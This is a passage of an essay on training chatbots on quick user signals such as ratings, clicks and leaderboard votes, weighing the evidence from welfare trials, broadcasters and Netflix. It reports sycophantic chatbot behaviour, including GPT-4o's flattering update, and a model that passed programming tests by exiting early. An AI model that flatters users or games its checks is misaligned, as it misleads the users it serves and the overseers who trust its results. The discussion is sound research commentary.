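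The ratings have other limits. They come from people who chose to leave feedback, they apply to a whole conversation, and they cover only Claude. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer to the same question, which is the comparison a developer would most want. Anthropic notes in its summary that users generally asked for these responses and accepted them with little resistance. Giving Ruth the draft she asked for respects her request, even if she later wishes she had waited.

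### How the cases compare

Only Chai's main signal, whether people carried on talking, fits the ordinary idea of revealed preference. A heart or a thumbs up is a verdict, so it is closer to a stated preference. The cases therefore give limited support to the claim that easily collected signals favour revealed preference. They fit the narrower version suggested by paid raters' comparisons much better, because in each case the signal mostly arrived within minutes of the answer, before anyone could know how things would turn out.

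Some of the datasets made by paid raters also show a taste for agreement, so users did not introduce it. But there are reasons to expect more of it from users. They are judging answers about their own lives, the model knows something about them, and those who react most often have the most influence on training. If 2% of users each left ten times as many hearts as each of the others, they would supply 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.98), or about 17%, of all the hearts, and their tastes would have a correspondingly large influence on a chatbot trained on hearts.

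All three large companies also had a more deliberately designed reward, which discouraged flattery more than users' raw reactions did, or at least did not encourage it. OpenAI's main reward had kept sycophancy down until the update diluted it. Meta's helpfulness score, based on expert annotators' comparisons, fell as heart reactions increased. Anthropic's preference model gave roughly neutral scores to the kinds of responses that users tended to rate with a thumbs-up. This is some evidence for keeping guided judgement as part of training, but it doesn't prove that the companies know best. Han and colleagues turned to heart reactions because they thought that annotators following a company's guidelines might not represent the product's users.

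How a company uses reactions may matter as much as whether it uses them. When Meta gave hearts the lower weight, its chatbot lost little helpfulness and didn't fall into repeated goodbyes. Negative reactions may also be safer to learn from than positive ones. OpenAI observes that a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. At Chai, reward models trained to avoid messages rated one or two stars out of four made conversations about 10% longer, while one trained to seek four stars made almost no difference. Some of Facebook's best results also came from predicting what people would dislike. But a company can learn from complaints only if users know at the time that something is wrong, and Ruth was pleased with the advice when she went to bed.

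## Do people fare better with the chatbots they rate highly?

Ruth liked her chatbot's advice, but her sister was still cool towards her in the spring. We can't tell from one case whether the advice made a difference. To test whether people fare better with chatbots they rate highly, researchers can give one group a chatbot that users tend to like and another group one that users like less, then compare how the groups are doing weeks later. Few have done exactly this. Most have compared chatbot users with non-users, or heavy users with light ones. Those comparisons help us judge whether chatbots are good for people, but not whether training chatbots on ratings makes them better or worse for their users.

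### A friendlier chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the trial closest to the ideal, described in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They trained a steering vector, a set of numbers that makes a model's answers friendlier when added to its internal calculations and more formal when subtracted. They used it to make five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. The coldest was businesslike, while the friendliest produced jokes, personal confidences and claims to have feelings. They randomly assigned 2,026 British adults to one of the versions and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

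Over the month, people rated the two friendlier versions 7.4 points more likeable than the two colder ones on a 100-point scale, but the friendlier versions did not leave people any better off at the end. The difference was −0.02 SD (95% CI −0.10 to 0.06) on a measure combining depression, anxiety and general well-being, and 0.05 SD (95% CI −0.04 to 0.13) on loneliness and social connection. The friendlier versions did improve people's mood slightly more during each conversation. On a hedonist view of welfare, that counts as a benefit, although the advantage shrank over the weeks.

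People's ratings also changed over the month. After the first conversation they found the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. Ratings of the friendlier versions fell by about 0.17 points per conversation, while ratings of the colder ones rose by 0.19. Even leaving welfare aside, early ratings can therefore mislead a developer about people's later opinions.

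Measuring retention might not have corrected the mistake. People who used the friendlier versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points, and were more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of all participants came to like their chatbot less while becoming sadder to leave it. For every 20 people who had a friendlier version instead of a colder one, about one more showed this pattern. This suggests that people might return to a chatbot they are enjoying less, though it doesn't establish that they were addicted, and much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when they were about to lose access.

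The researchers also randomly assigned people to talk about either personal matters or British politics. People liked the personal conversations slightly more, but those who had them ended the month with emotional health 0.09 SD lower than those who discussed politics. In a parallel study, 1,506 people had only one conversation, at the start of the month. Compared with them, people who discussed politics all month finished 0.16 SD better off, while people who discussed personal matters were no different. The gap between the two topics may therefore reflect a benefit from discussing politics rather than harm from personal conversations, though the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies.

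### Flattery after a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report an experiment much like Ruth's evening. They asked 800 people to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot over eight exchanges. Half got a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the participants' actions as justified, and half got one instructed to treat them as unjustified.

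On seven-point scales, people who got the flattering version rated its answers 0.46 points higher and their willingness to use it again 0.61 points higher. They also felt more in the right, by 1.03 points, and were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 0.49 points. This may be partly because the flattering version mentioned the other person's point of view less often. In a second experiment, 804 people read a made-up dilemma and one answer to it, and the effects on feeling in the right and on willingness to repair the relationship were both larger.

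The answers people preferred made them less inclined to make peace. We can't tell from the experiment how much of the difference flattery caused, because the other chatbot was instructed to find fault, which could have made people unusually apologetic. The survey also came straight after the conversation, so it measured intentions rather than actual apologies. And people who are more willing to apologise aren't necessarily better off. Someone whose sister is unkind to her, for example, may do well to stay angry for a while.

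### Advice that people follow

Following advice is a stronger sign of approval than a thumbs up, because it takes effort. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group of about one in nine discussed their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem reported following the chatbot's advice, as did 59.5% of the control group, who had received advice about their hobbies.

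Just after the conversation, the people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 points lower than the control group on a well-being score drawn from ten questionnaires. By the follow-up, the difference was −0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04. Those who had followed the advice felt better than those who hadn't, but this was equally true of people who had followed suggestions about their hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to make changes both follow advice and feel better anyway.

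In one comparison within the trial, however, behaviour and welfare both improved a little, as a developer who trains on behaviour would hope. When the chatbot had personal information about its users, 77.7% followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it didn't, and well-being at follow-up was 0.05 points higher.

The researchers screened out the few messages that seemed harmful, so their result applies to fairly safe advice. They also relied on participants' own reports of what they did. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. They preferred the AI's advice to another person's, but neither kind of advice changed how they split the money.

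### When people use chatbots more

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished. The trial compared text, a neutral voice and a more expressive, "engaging" voice. People averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text.

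In the first version of the paper, Fang and colleagues reported that voice users were less lonely than text users who spent the same time on the chatbot. But the voices made people spend longer on it, so adjusting for time undoes some of the benefit of random assignment. In a revised version, they report no significant effects of the assigned conditions on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use, even though people used one version of the chatbot about 40% more than another.

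People who chose to use ChatGPT more fared worse, whichever version they had. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports that the heaviest users in the trial had become more dependent and were socialising less. Heavy use may have harmed this group without the harm showing in the averages, or a bad month may have led people both to withdraw from their friends and to talk to a chatbot.

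A much larger French trial avoids that ambiguity because it randomly assigned people to use a chatbot more. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked some people to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while others carried on as usual. The first group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* that the trial included 12,365 people and that those in the chatbot group rated their conversations as enjoyable. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family.

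This is the best evidence of harm alongside enjoyment. But participants were told to talk about themselves every day, and people who choose to do so might react differently. The study also compared using the chatbot with ordinary life rather than with using a less likeable chatbot, so a chatbot trained to be less enjoyable might have done just as much harm.

Surveys of people who chose to use companion chatbots have found more mixed results. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters and simulated friends. Overall, people who used the app more intensively had higher well-being. But people who used it mainly for companionship had well-being about 0.48 standard deviations lower than others, and the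 gap was wider among those who used it intensively or confided in it a lot.

They also found that people with fewer friends were more likely to seek companionship from the app, so loneliness may have come first. A follow-up, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 439 users again after about a year. How much people used the app at the start did not directly predict their later well-being. The two had a small indirect link of 0.02 to 0.03 SD, because people who used the app heavily at the start tended to remain heavy users, and heavy users reported lower well-being. But later use and later well-being were measured in the same survey, so it is still unclear which affected the other.

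In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. Using chatbots more for company predicted more loneliness later, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict disconnection.

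### When people liked a chatbot and benefited

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from chatbots that experts designed for a particular purpose. In a trial published in 2025, Michael Heinz and colleagues gave Therabot, a therapy chatbot, to about half of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and put the rest on a waiting list. After four weeks, symptoms had improved much more in the Therabot group. For depression, the difference between the groups was roughly 0.8 to 0.9 standard deviations. Users rated their bond with the chatbot about as highly as patients typically rate theirs with a human therapist. Some of the improvement may have come from getting any help at all, since people on the waiting list knew they were getting none.

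In studies of AI tutors, students' impressions have sometimes matched how much they learned and sometimes not. Gregory Kestin and colleagues found that 194 Harvard physics students learned more from a carefully designed AI tutor than from an active-learning class, and felt more engaged. In a trial with nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school pupils, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found that a plain chatbot improved scores on practice problems by 48%. On a later exam without it, those pupils scored 17% lower than pupils who had never had it, and they didn't realise they had learned less. A second version, which gave hints instead of answers, largely avoided the loss. If knowledge is part of welfare, as some objective list theories hold, the plain chatbot made these pupils worse off even though it seemed to be helping.

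Therabot and the Harvard tutor show that a chatbot can be both popular and good for people, but not that training on popularity would produce such a chatbot. Experts wrote Therabot's training conversations, so its ratings could reflect its quality without having shaped it. If a developer then trained it to earn higher ratings, the ratings might stop reflecting its quality, as Goodhart's law would predict.

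Results for loneliness depend on what the chatbot is compared with and how long researchers wait before measuring. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) found that talking to a companion chatbot made people less lonely, including over a week of daily use, and that feeling heard helped explain the improvement. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (2026), Li, Folk and colleagues assigned 296 first-year students to text a supportive chatbot, text another student or write a short journal entry every day for two weeks. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that students felt less negative after using the chatbot than after journaling, but only those who texted another student became less lonely.

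Those students were also the most likely to carry on after the study ended, followed by the chatbot group and then the journal group. People were most inclined to keep doing what had helped them, so their behaviour was a better guide to their welfare than their immediate mood. This is the clearest case in these trials of revealed preference matching welfare, and it emerged when people were free to stop.

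Other studies found smaller benefits, if any. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), loneliness fell over a semester among all the students in the trial, but slightly faster among those who had an AI well-being app called Flourish. The standardised difference was only 0.03, and some of the researchers work for the app's developer. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) found that a nutrition chatbot had little or no effect on diet or emotional well-being over seven weeks. In *Bloom* (2025), people using an exercise app increased their activity by about the same amount with or without its AI coach, though those with the coach came to see their activity levels more positively.

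### No detectable benefit, or harm?

The table compares what people liked or used with how they fared. The last column gives the smallest difference that each trial had about an 80% chance of detecting. For most trials it comes from the usual sample-size rule, which simplifies to 4/√n standard deviations for n people per group. For the trials by Kirk and Luettgau, it comes from the width of their published intervals.

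| Study and comparison | What people liked or did more | How they fared | Together or apart? | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues: friendlier or colder chatbot | Liked the friendlier one | No detectable difference | Apart: no benefit found | 0.11 SD |
| Kirk and colleagues: personal or political topics | Liked personal topics slightly more | Emotional health slightly lower | Apart: worse | 0.11 SD |
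| Cheng and colleagues: flattering or critical chatbot | Rated the flattering one higher | Less willing to repair a quarrel | Apart, if repair is good for them | 0.20 SD |
| Luettgau and colleagues: advice or hobbies | Followed advice more often | No detectable difference at follow-up | Apart: no benefit found | 0.08 points |
| Luettgau and colleagues: with or without personal information | Followed personalised advice more often | Well-being slightly higher | Together | 0.05 points |
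| Fang and colleagues: engaging voice or text | Used the engaging voice longer | No detectable difference | Apart: no benefit found | 0.22 SD |
| Fréget and colleagues: daily AI conversations or usual life | Enjoyed the conversations | Lonelier and less satisfied | Apart: worse | 0.05 SD |
| Li and colleagues: student, chatbot or journal | Most likely to keep texting a student | Less lonely only with a student | Together | 0.40 SD |
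| Heinz: Therabot or waiting list | Rated the bond highly | Fewer symptoms | Together | 0.39 SD |
| Kestin: AI tutor or class | More engaged with the tutor | Learned more | Together | – |
| Bastani: plain chatbot or none | Didn't notice learning less | Lower exam scores | Apart: worse | – |
| Zhang and colleagues: survey of Character.AI users | Used it more intensively | Higher overall, lower with companionship use | Could not be told | – |
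| Zhang and colleagues: follow-up after a year | Kept using it heavily | Slightly lower | Could not be told | – |
| Folk and Dunn: changes over a year | Used it more for company | Lonelier on one of two measures | Could not be told | – |
| *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, *When LLMs Can't Help*, *Bloom* | No comparison of liking with outcome | Small benefit or none | Could not be told | – |

The simple rule overstates the smallest effect a trial can detect if the trial measures people at the start and adjusts for their initial scores. If initial and final scores have a correlation of 0.8, adjustment reduces the detectable difference by 40%, so the ChatGPT trial might have been able to detect 0.13 SD instead of 0.22. It could still have missed an effect of 0.09 SD, which is how much people gained from a month without Facebook. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot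 Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to either talk to a companion chatbot or play word games for ten minutes a day. It found no significant effect on social health after three weeks, but with about 90 people in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.42 SD or more.

Intervals are more informative than statistical significance alone. In the trial of friendlier chatbots, the interval for emotional health makes a benefit of more than 0.06 SD unlikely, but is compatible with harm of up to 0.10 SD. So we can be fairly confident that making the chatbot more likeable did little for people's emotional health within a month, but much less confident that it did no harm. The French trial had about 6,000 people in each group, so a harm could be statistically significant but too small for most people to notice. For example, the trial could detect a drop of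 0.05 SD, which would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 48th percentile.

To detect a difference of 0.05 SD between two chatbots, a developer would need about 6,400 people for each, or roughly 2,300 if it adjusted for initial scores that had a correlation of 0.8 with final scores. An academic team would find that expensive, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could recruit that many volunteers for a major release.

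## Is ease of measurement the cause, and does it always favour revealed preference?

A company that could afford such a trial but trains on quick reactions anyway may have reasons unrelated to the difficulty of measuring well-being. Engagement may earn it money. Its developers may believe they should serve people's preferences. Or it may be competing for users and for places on public leaderboards that rank chatbots by how much people like their answers. Any of these could lead to the same product as measurability bias, so we need cases where the explanations predict different things.

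| Explanation | If well-being became as easy to record as a click | In an organisation that earns nothing from attention |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of measurement | Developers switch to it | Clicks and watch time are still the target |
| Profit | Developers switch only if it raises revenue | Something else is the target |
| Belief in preferences | Developers keep training on preferences | Preferences are the target, including ones that are costly to collect |
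| Competition | Developers switch only if it wins users | Engagement is the target if the audience could leave for a rival |

Nobody has been able to observe the first situation, but some public broadcasters come close to the second.

### Broadcasters with a public mission

British households fund the BBC mainly through a licence fee, and it carries no advertising in the UK. In *Recommenders With Values*, members of its recommendations team explain that public service values are hard to measure, so the team has no clearly defined quantity to optimise. Once a recommender is running, they judge it by how often people click its suggestions, a measure they call "a very rough approximation" of what the BBC values.

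Before the BBC launches a new recommendation system, editors score sample recommendations, and the system's quality must stay above a threshold for a set number of weeks. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inform, educate, entertain... and recommend?* (2022), the BBC's data scientists first compared news recommenders on automatic measures, such as whether a list included an article the reader opened within the next 30 minutes. Editors disliked some of the prototypes that scored higher, so the team made editors' judgements its main test. The BBC therefore used the better but more laborious measure when a sample was enough, and fell back on clicks for the live service. Ease of measurement predicts this pattern, and advertising revenue can't explain it.

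Competition could still explain part of the focus on engagement. Koen Muylaert of the Belgian broadcaster VRT told the institute that VRT wants more activity on its platform "because we have to fight for market share". The BBC's audio service had a target of reaching 900,000 people under 35 by March 2022. A broadcaster with a duty to serve everyone fails at part of its job if young people stop listening, so engagement is partly a public goal. The BBC's product managers also define value partly by whether people choose a product over other uses of their time, which is close to a belief in revealed preference.

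A platform can have a better measure and still give it little weight. The Dutch broadcaster NPO asks a panel of 1,500 experts and ordinary citizens to score the "public value" of everything on its on-demand platform from 1 to 100. It uses the scores in one section of the platform, but gives them a low weight because it found that too much weight made people much less likely to watch what it recommended. NPO already had the scores, so the difficulty of collecting them can't explain the low weight.

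NPO could have counted popularity and still put its mission first, because a programme does no good unless someone watches it. Suppose a drama has a public value of 40 and a 20% chance of being watched, while a documentary has a public value of 90 and a 5% chance. The drama delivers 0.2 × 40 = 8 points on average and the documentary only 0.05 × 90 = 4.5. Even a broadcaster that cared only about public value should recommend the drama first, unless the documentary's chance of being watched rose to about 9%. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* similarly argues that under every business model, including philanthropy, a system that produces no engagement is one that nobody uses. The presence of engagement in a recommender's formula is therefore weak evidence of either greed or measurability bias, and its weight relative to the other terms is more informative.

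The Ada Lovelace Institute also found that public broadcasters set clearer goals for entertainment than for news, partly because their developers could reuse commercial experience and open-source software. Engagement is easy for them to measure partly because commercial companies have already built the tools.

### Netflix and ChatGPT without advertising

Netflix sold no advertising in 2017, when it replaced its five-star ratings with thumbs up and thumbs down. Variety reported that Netflix had at one point collected more than 10 billion star ratings, and that over half its members had rated more than 50 titles. But members gave documentaries five stars and silly films three, then watched the silly films more often. Todd Yellin, the executive in charge of the product, said Netflix had made ratings less important because "the implicit signal of your behavior is more important".

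Netflix thus gave less weight to ratings, a form of stated preference, even though it had plenty of them, and advertising doesn't explain the change either. A shortage of ratings better explains an earlier change. According to Partnership on AI, recommenders in the 1990s asked people for ratings, and designers turned to clicks and purchases because it was hard to get people to rate every item.

Yellin's comparison doesn't establish which signal was closer to members' welfare, because Netflix judged the stars by whether they matched what people watched.

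The thumbs were easier to collect, and they increased the number of ratings by 200%. A star rating can carry at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits of information, and a thumb at most 1 bit. Three thumbs can therefore tell a company more than the one star rating they replace, even though each is cruder. But Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs* also gives a reason that concerns meaning. Many members thought of stars as reviews for other people, whereas they understood that a thumb would change their own suggestions. The new signal was both more plentiful and clearer, so the case can't separate the two motives. (In 2022 Netflix added a double thumbs up, which restored some of the lost detail.)

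ChatGPT carried no advertising when OpenAI released its flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025, so advertising revenue can't have been the direct cause of the flattery. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published that August, said that OpenAI didn't measure success by time spent or clicks but did pay attention to whether users returned daily, weekly or monthly. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), which announced the company's advertising plans the following January, repeated that it did not optimise for time spent and said that advertisements would not influence answers.

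By the end of August 2026, advertising was earning OpenAI money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). If this income had led OpenAI to maximise time spent, we would expect people to use ChatGPT for longer. But Digiday reported estimates that daily time per active user fell from 25.2 to 20.6 minutes between early March and mid-May, early in the advertising pilot. This period is too short to settle the matter, and average time can fall because a product attracts more light users.

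Advertising has nevertheless given OpenAI another signal that is easy to record. Advertisers can now pay by the click, and OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* describes a click as a possible sign that an ad "was relevant and helped someone move forward". There is no public evidence that OpenAI trains ChatGPT on these clicks, but a company that wanted to train on clicks would probably justify it in the same way.

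These cases are evidence that advertising isn't a necessary cause, but they don't count against the profit motive in general. Subscribers who stop watching may cancel, and a chatbot with more daily users may be worth more to investors. Still, companies sometimes accept less engagement. Mark Zuckerberg said that showing fewer viral videos in late 2017 had cut the time people spent on Facebook by about 5%. But Facebook's next target, "meaningful social interactions", was no harder to measure than time spent.

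### Competing to be liked

In December 2025 Sam Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT after Google and others had gained ground. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, report that he asked staff to make "better use of user signals". These include one-click reactions from users, but not evaluations by professionals. OpenAI already had access to both, and user signals hadn't become easier to collect that month, but competition had increased. Fortune (2025) adds that the company delayed its advertising plans to concentrate on the product, so immediate advertising revenue doesn't seem to have been the motive either.

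The longer version of the newspaper report, which Low (2025) reprints in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, connects user signals to LM Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. Google's Gemini 3 had just overtaken OpenAI there, and Altman's memo said that OpenAI should top such rankings. OpenAI had earlier trained GPT-4o on comparisons that ChatGPT showed users millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on these signals improved little on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning but did far better than expected on LM Arena. Some staff had warned that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe.

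*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found a similar split in an experiment that kept the amount of training data fixed and increased the share that came from the Arena. The models improved on a test that closely tracks Arena rankings, but not on broader tests. The paper also found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model on the site and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

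Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if every version is equally good. If the error in each version's score has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of 27 independent scores will be about 20 points too high on average. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that leaderboards based on visitors' votes measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, not how well a system performs in long tasks with real consequences. That may be too dismissive, because visitors can also notice when an answer is clear or useful. But they vote before they know the results of following it.

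Competition best explains why OpenAI turned to user signals when it did. Ease of measurement may explain why companies compete over votes. A public ranking needs a number that outsiders can collect quickly for many models. A ranking based on how users were doing six months later would often describe models that their developers had already replaced. Rival companies therefore have an incentive to optimise for whatever they can compare in public, even if none of them would choose to do so without competition.

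### Do developers believe in preferences?

Economists' respect for people's choices has a counterpart in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in ways people intend or value. If people disagree about what a good life is, a developer can avoid imposing its own answer by serving their preferences. This is a legitimate reason to use preferences, not just an excuse for using data that is easy to collect.

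In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes several things an AI system might follow: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests or well-being, or moral values. He finds problems with each. Revealed preferences can harm the person who has them or others, while a system that pursues people's interests may override what they want. Gabriel favours principles that people with different moral views could accept as fair.

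Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that most work on alignment treats preferences as more basic than they are. They identify four assumptions behind this "preferentist" approach:

- People act, roughly, to maximise the satisfaction of their preferences.
- A rational agent maximises expected utility, meaning the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.
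- Aligning a system with one person means satisfying that person's preferences.
- Aligning it with many people means satisfying their combined preferences.

The usual model of choice allows for mistakes by making better options more likely but not certain:

P(choice) ∝ e^(β × expected utility)

Here β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose Ruth watches another clip instead of going to bed 73% of the time. If β is 1, the clip is worth one unit more to her than going to bed. If β is −1, going to bed is worth one unit more, and she tends to choose the worse option. Both explanations fit her choices equally well, which is an extreme case of the problem Benthall and Shekman raised.

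Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and that some values can't be traded off on a single scale. They propose that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone affected should negotiate those standards. Such a standard might require Ruth's chatbot to ask about her sister's side, whether or not Ruth would like the question. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that interaction with AI partly creates people's preferences. A developer who looks only at whether preferences are satisfied therefore can't tell a system that respects people from one that has taught them to want what it provides.

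A defender of preferences could reply that these objections mostly concern crude preferences. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell argues that machines should aim to satisfy human preferences, but he includes preferences about everything a person might care about, far into the future. Ruth could have preferences about how her tastes change and object to an app that shaped them without her consent. Under the proposed alternative, somebody would have to find out which standards people would agree to, and a company could write rules for a "good assistant" that served its own interests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that the agreement should include all the relevant parties, but reaching one would be slow and expensive.

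Whoever is right, this debate doesn't explain why developers use clicks. A belief in preferences might explain why a company doesn't aim directly at welfare, but it can't explain why the company uses clicks rather than considered judgements, such as Ruth's decision to be in bed by ten. Some people in the industry also don't believe that feeds should simply follow clicks. Stray and Hadfield report in *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* (2023) that some platform employees agree with critics that feeds should aim at long-term value to users. They also describe working with Meta employees on a Facebook experiment in which ranking responds to participants' feedback over several months.

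### Easy signals that reward something else

Mathematics and programming are a test of whether ease of measurement favours revealed preference at all, because a computer can often check the answers. Developers give a model a problem, then compare its final answer with the known one or run its code against a set of tests. The model scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, whether or not anyone likes the answer. Once the problems and tests exist, these checks take seconds and need no raters.

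In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained on such rewards. During training, the model's score on problems from an American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek chose not to use a learned reward model, because R1-Zero might learn to exploit it and retraining the reward model would take extra resources. DeepSeek did use reward models based on human preferences to train R1, the more general model it released alongside R1-Zero, on open-ended requests that no program could check.

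The same developer therefore trained on correctness where it was easy to check, and on preference where it wasn't. This supports the idea that ease of measurement influences what developers train on, but contradicts the idea that it always favours preference. Correctness is also closer to a considered preference here than a rating is. People who ask for a program generally want one that works, yet raters in the experiment by Wen and colleagues often approved programs that didn't.

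Automatic checks are still proxies. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a model that had learned to pass programming tests without solving the problem, for example by making the program exit before all the tests had run. Correctness is also different from welfare, and rewarding correct solutions wouldn't have protected the Turkish pupils' learning when they practised with a plain chatbot.

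The Ada Lovelace Institute found that public broadcasters paid more attention to diversity and universality than to values such as accountability, because those two were easiest to turn into product goals. Within diversity, counting genres is easier than measuring the range of viewpoints. Ease of measurement influenced which public values the broadcasters pursued, none of which is a revealed preference.

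Some outcomes related to welfare are also easy to record. A watch can estimate how long Ruth slept, and a computer can mark an exam. The NHS talking therapies programme in England asks patients to complete short questionnaires about depression and anxiety at each session, and has before-and-after scores for nearly everyone who completes treatment. But some preferences are hard to record. Nobody can tell from a log how Ruth would want to spend her evenings if she thought it over, or whether students would prefer an app not to exist.

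What distinguishes the signals that developers use most is that they arrive quickly and clearly belong to one item or answer.

| Signal | When it arrives | Can a developer trace it to one output? | What it mainly reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click or watch time | Within seconds or minutes | Yes | Revealed preference |
| Thumbs up | Within minutes | Yes | Immediate approval |
| Code passes its tests | Within seconds or minutes | Yes | Correctness |
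| Sleep recorded by a watch | Next morning | Rarely | One part of welfare |
| Exam result | Weeks or months later | Rarely | Learning |
| Judgement about how to spend one's evenings | When somebody asks | No | Considered preference |

Ruth's watch could record her bad night as easily as the app recorded her clips, but it couldn't show whether the cause was the last clip, the quarrel or her day at work. A developer could run an experiment to find out how the app affects sleep on average, but would still not know which of the thirty-one clips to rank lower.

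These cases are still consistent with the narrower claim that, among the signals that would serve an organisation's purposes, ease of measurement favours those that arrive soon after an output and can be traced to it. Profit, competition and public duty influence those purposes, and an organisation may give a measure little weight even after paying to collect it. The favoured signals are mostly revealed preferences on feeds, immediate approval in open-ended conversations, and correctness in mathematics and programming.

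By this account, quick signals do the most harm when the important consequences come late or depend on many things at once. This is the case when Ruth asks about her sister, but not when she asks about her bicycle chain.

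## Can well-being be made usable as a training signal?

A developer training the next version of a chatbot can't wait until spring to learn whether Ruth and her sister have made up. It needs a signal that arrives sooner or costs less but is still related to how Ruth's life goes. Researchers have looked for one in behaviour that companies already log, feedback from people who know how things turned out, written standards that an AI judge can apply, and better questions about what people value.

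### Anchoring behaviour to one trusted button

Milli and colleagues built a measure of value for Twitter's notifications around the button whose meaning they trusted most, "See less often". They didn't trust likes as much, because people also like a tweet to bookmark it or to end a conversation. They treated value as a yes-or-no fact about each notification that nobody can observe directly. They then assumed that half of all notifications have value and that nobody taps "See less often" on one of those. The rest comes from data. A simplified version with invented numbers works like this:

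1. Users tap the button on 1% of all notifications. Every tap falls on the half without value, so users tap it on 2% of those.
2. Users tap it on 0.8% of the notifications they reply to. If the 2% rate applied here too, 0.8 / 2 = 40% of these notifications would have no value, so a reply would mean a 60% chance of value.
3. Users tap it on 3% of the notifications they click, because they often click to find out what something is before rejecting it. By the same arithmetic, 150% of clicked notifications would have no value, which is impossible.
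4. The tap rate must therefore depend on whether the user clicked. To work out how, the researchers used notifications that Twitter had sent at random, and assumed that none of them had value. Suppose users click 6% of the random notifications and 8% of ordinary ones. Half of the ordinary ones have no value, so clicks on those make up 0.5 × 6 = 3 out of every 8, or 37.5%. A click now means a 62.5% chance of value.
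5. All the taps that follow a click come from that 37.5%, so the tap rate among clicked notifications without value is 3 / 0.375 = 8%. Users have to click before they can reply, so 0.8 / 8 = 10% of the notifications they reply to have no value. A reply means a 90% chance of value.

The researchers ran into the problem in step 3 with real data. When they ignored the links between behaviours, most of their estimates were negative. Their full model, fitted to three days of Twitter data, estimated the chance of value at 65% after a click, 77% after watching a video, 93% after a reply and 95% if the user lingered for more than 12 seconds. A recommender could rank items by this probability instead of using hand-picked weights.

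This method mainly reduces the amount of clear feedback needed, since it uses a rare but clear signal to interpret a huge log of ambiguous ones. Step 4 is its weak point. If Twitter's algorithm had been choosing notifications to get clicks, people would click its choices more often than random ones whether or not they valued them, and the model would count the extra clicks as value. The paper warns about this and recommends checking such a measure against users' survey answers, but the only check it reports is whether the estimates looked sensible, for example whether a reply counted for more than a click.

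The anchor also determines what "value" means. Ruth had no complaint about any single clip, so she would probably not have tapped "See less often" on the thirty-first, and the method would have recorded the evening as a success.

### Separating impulse from utility in return visits

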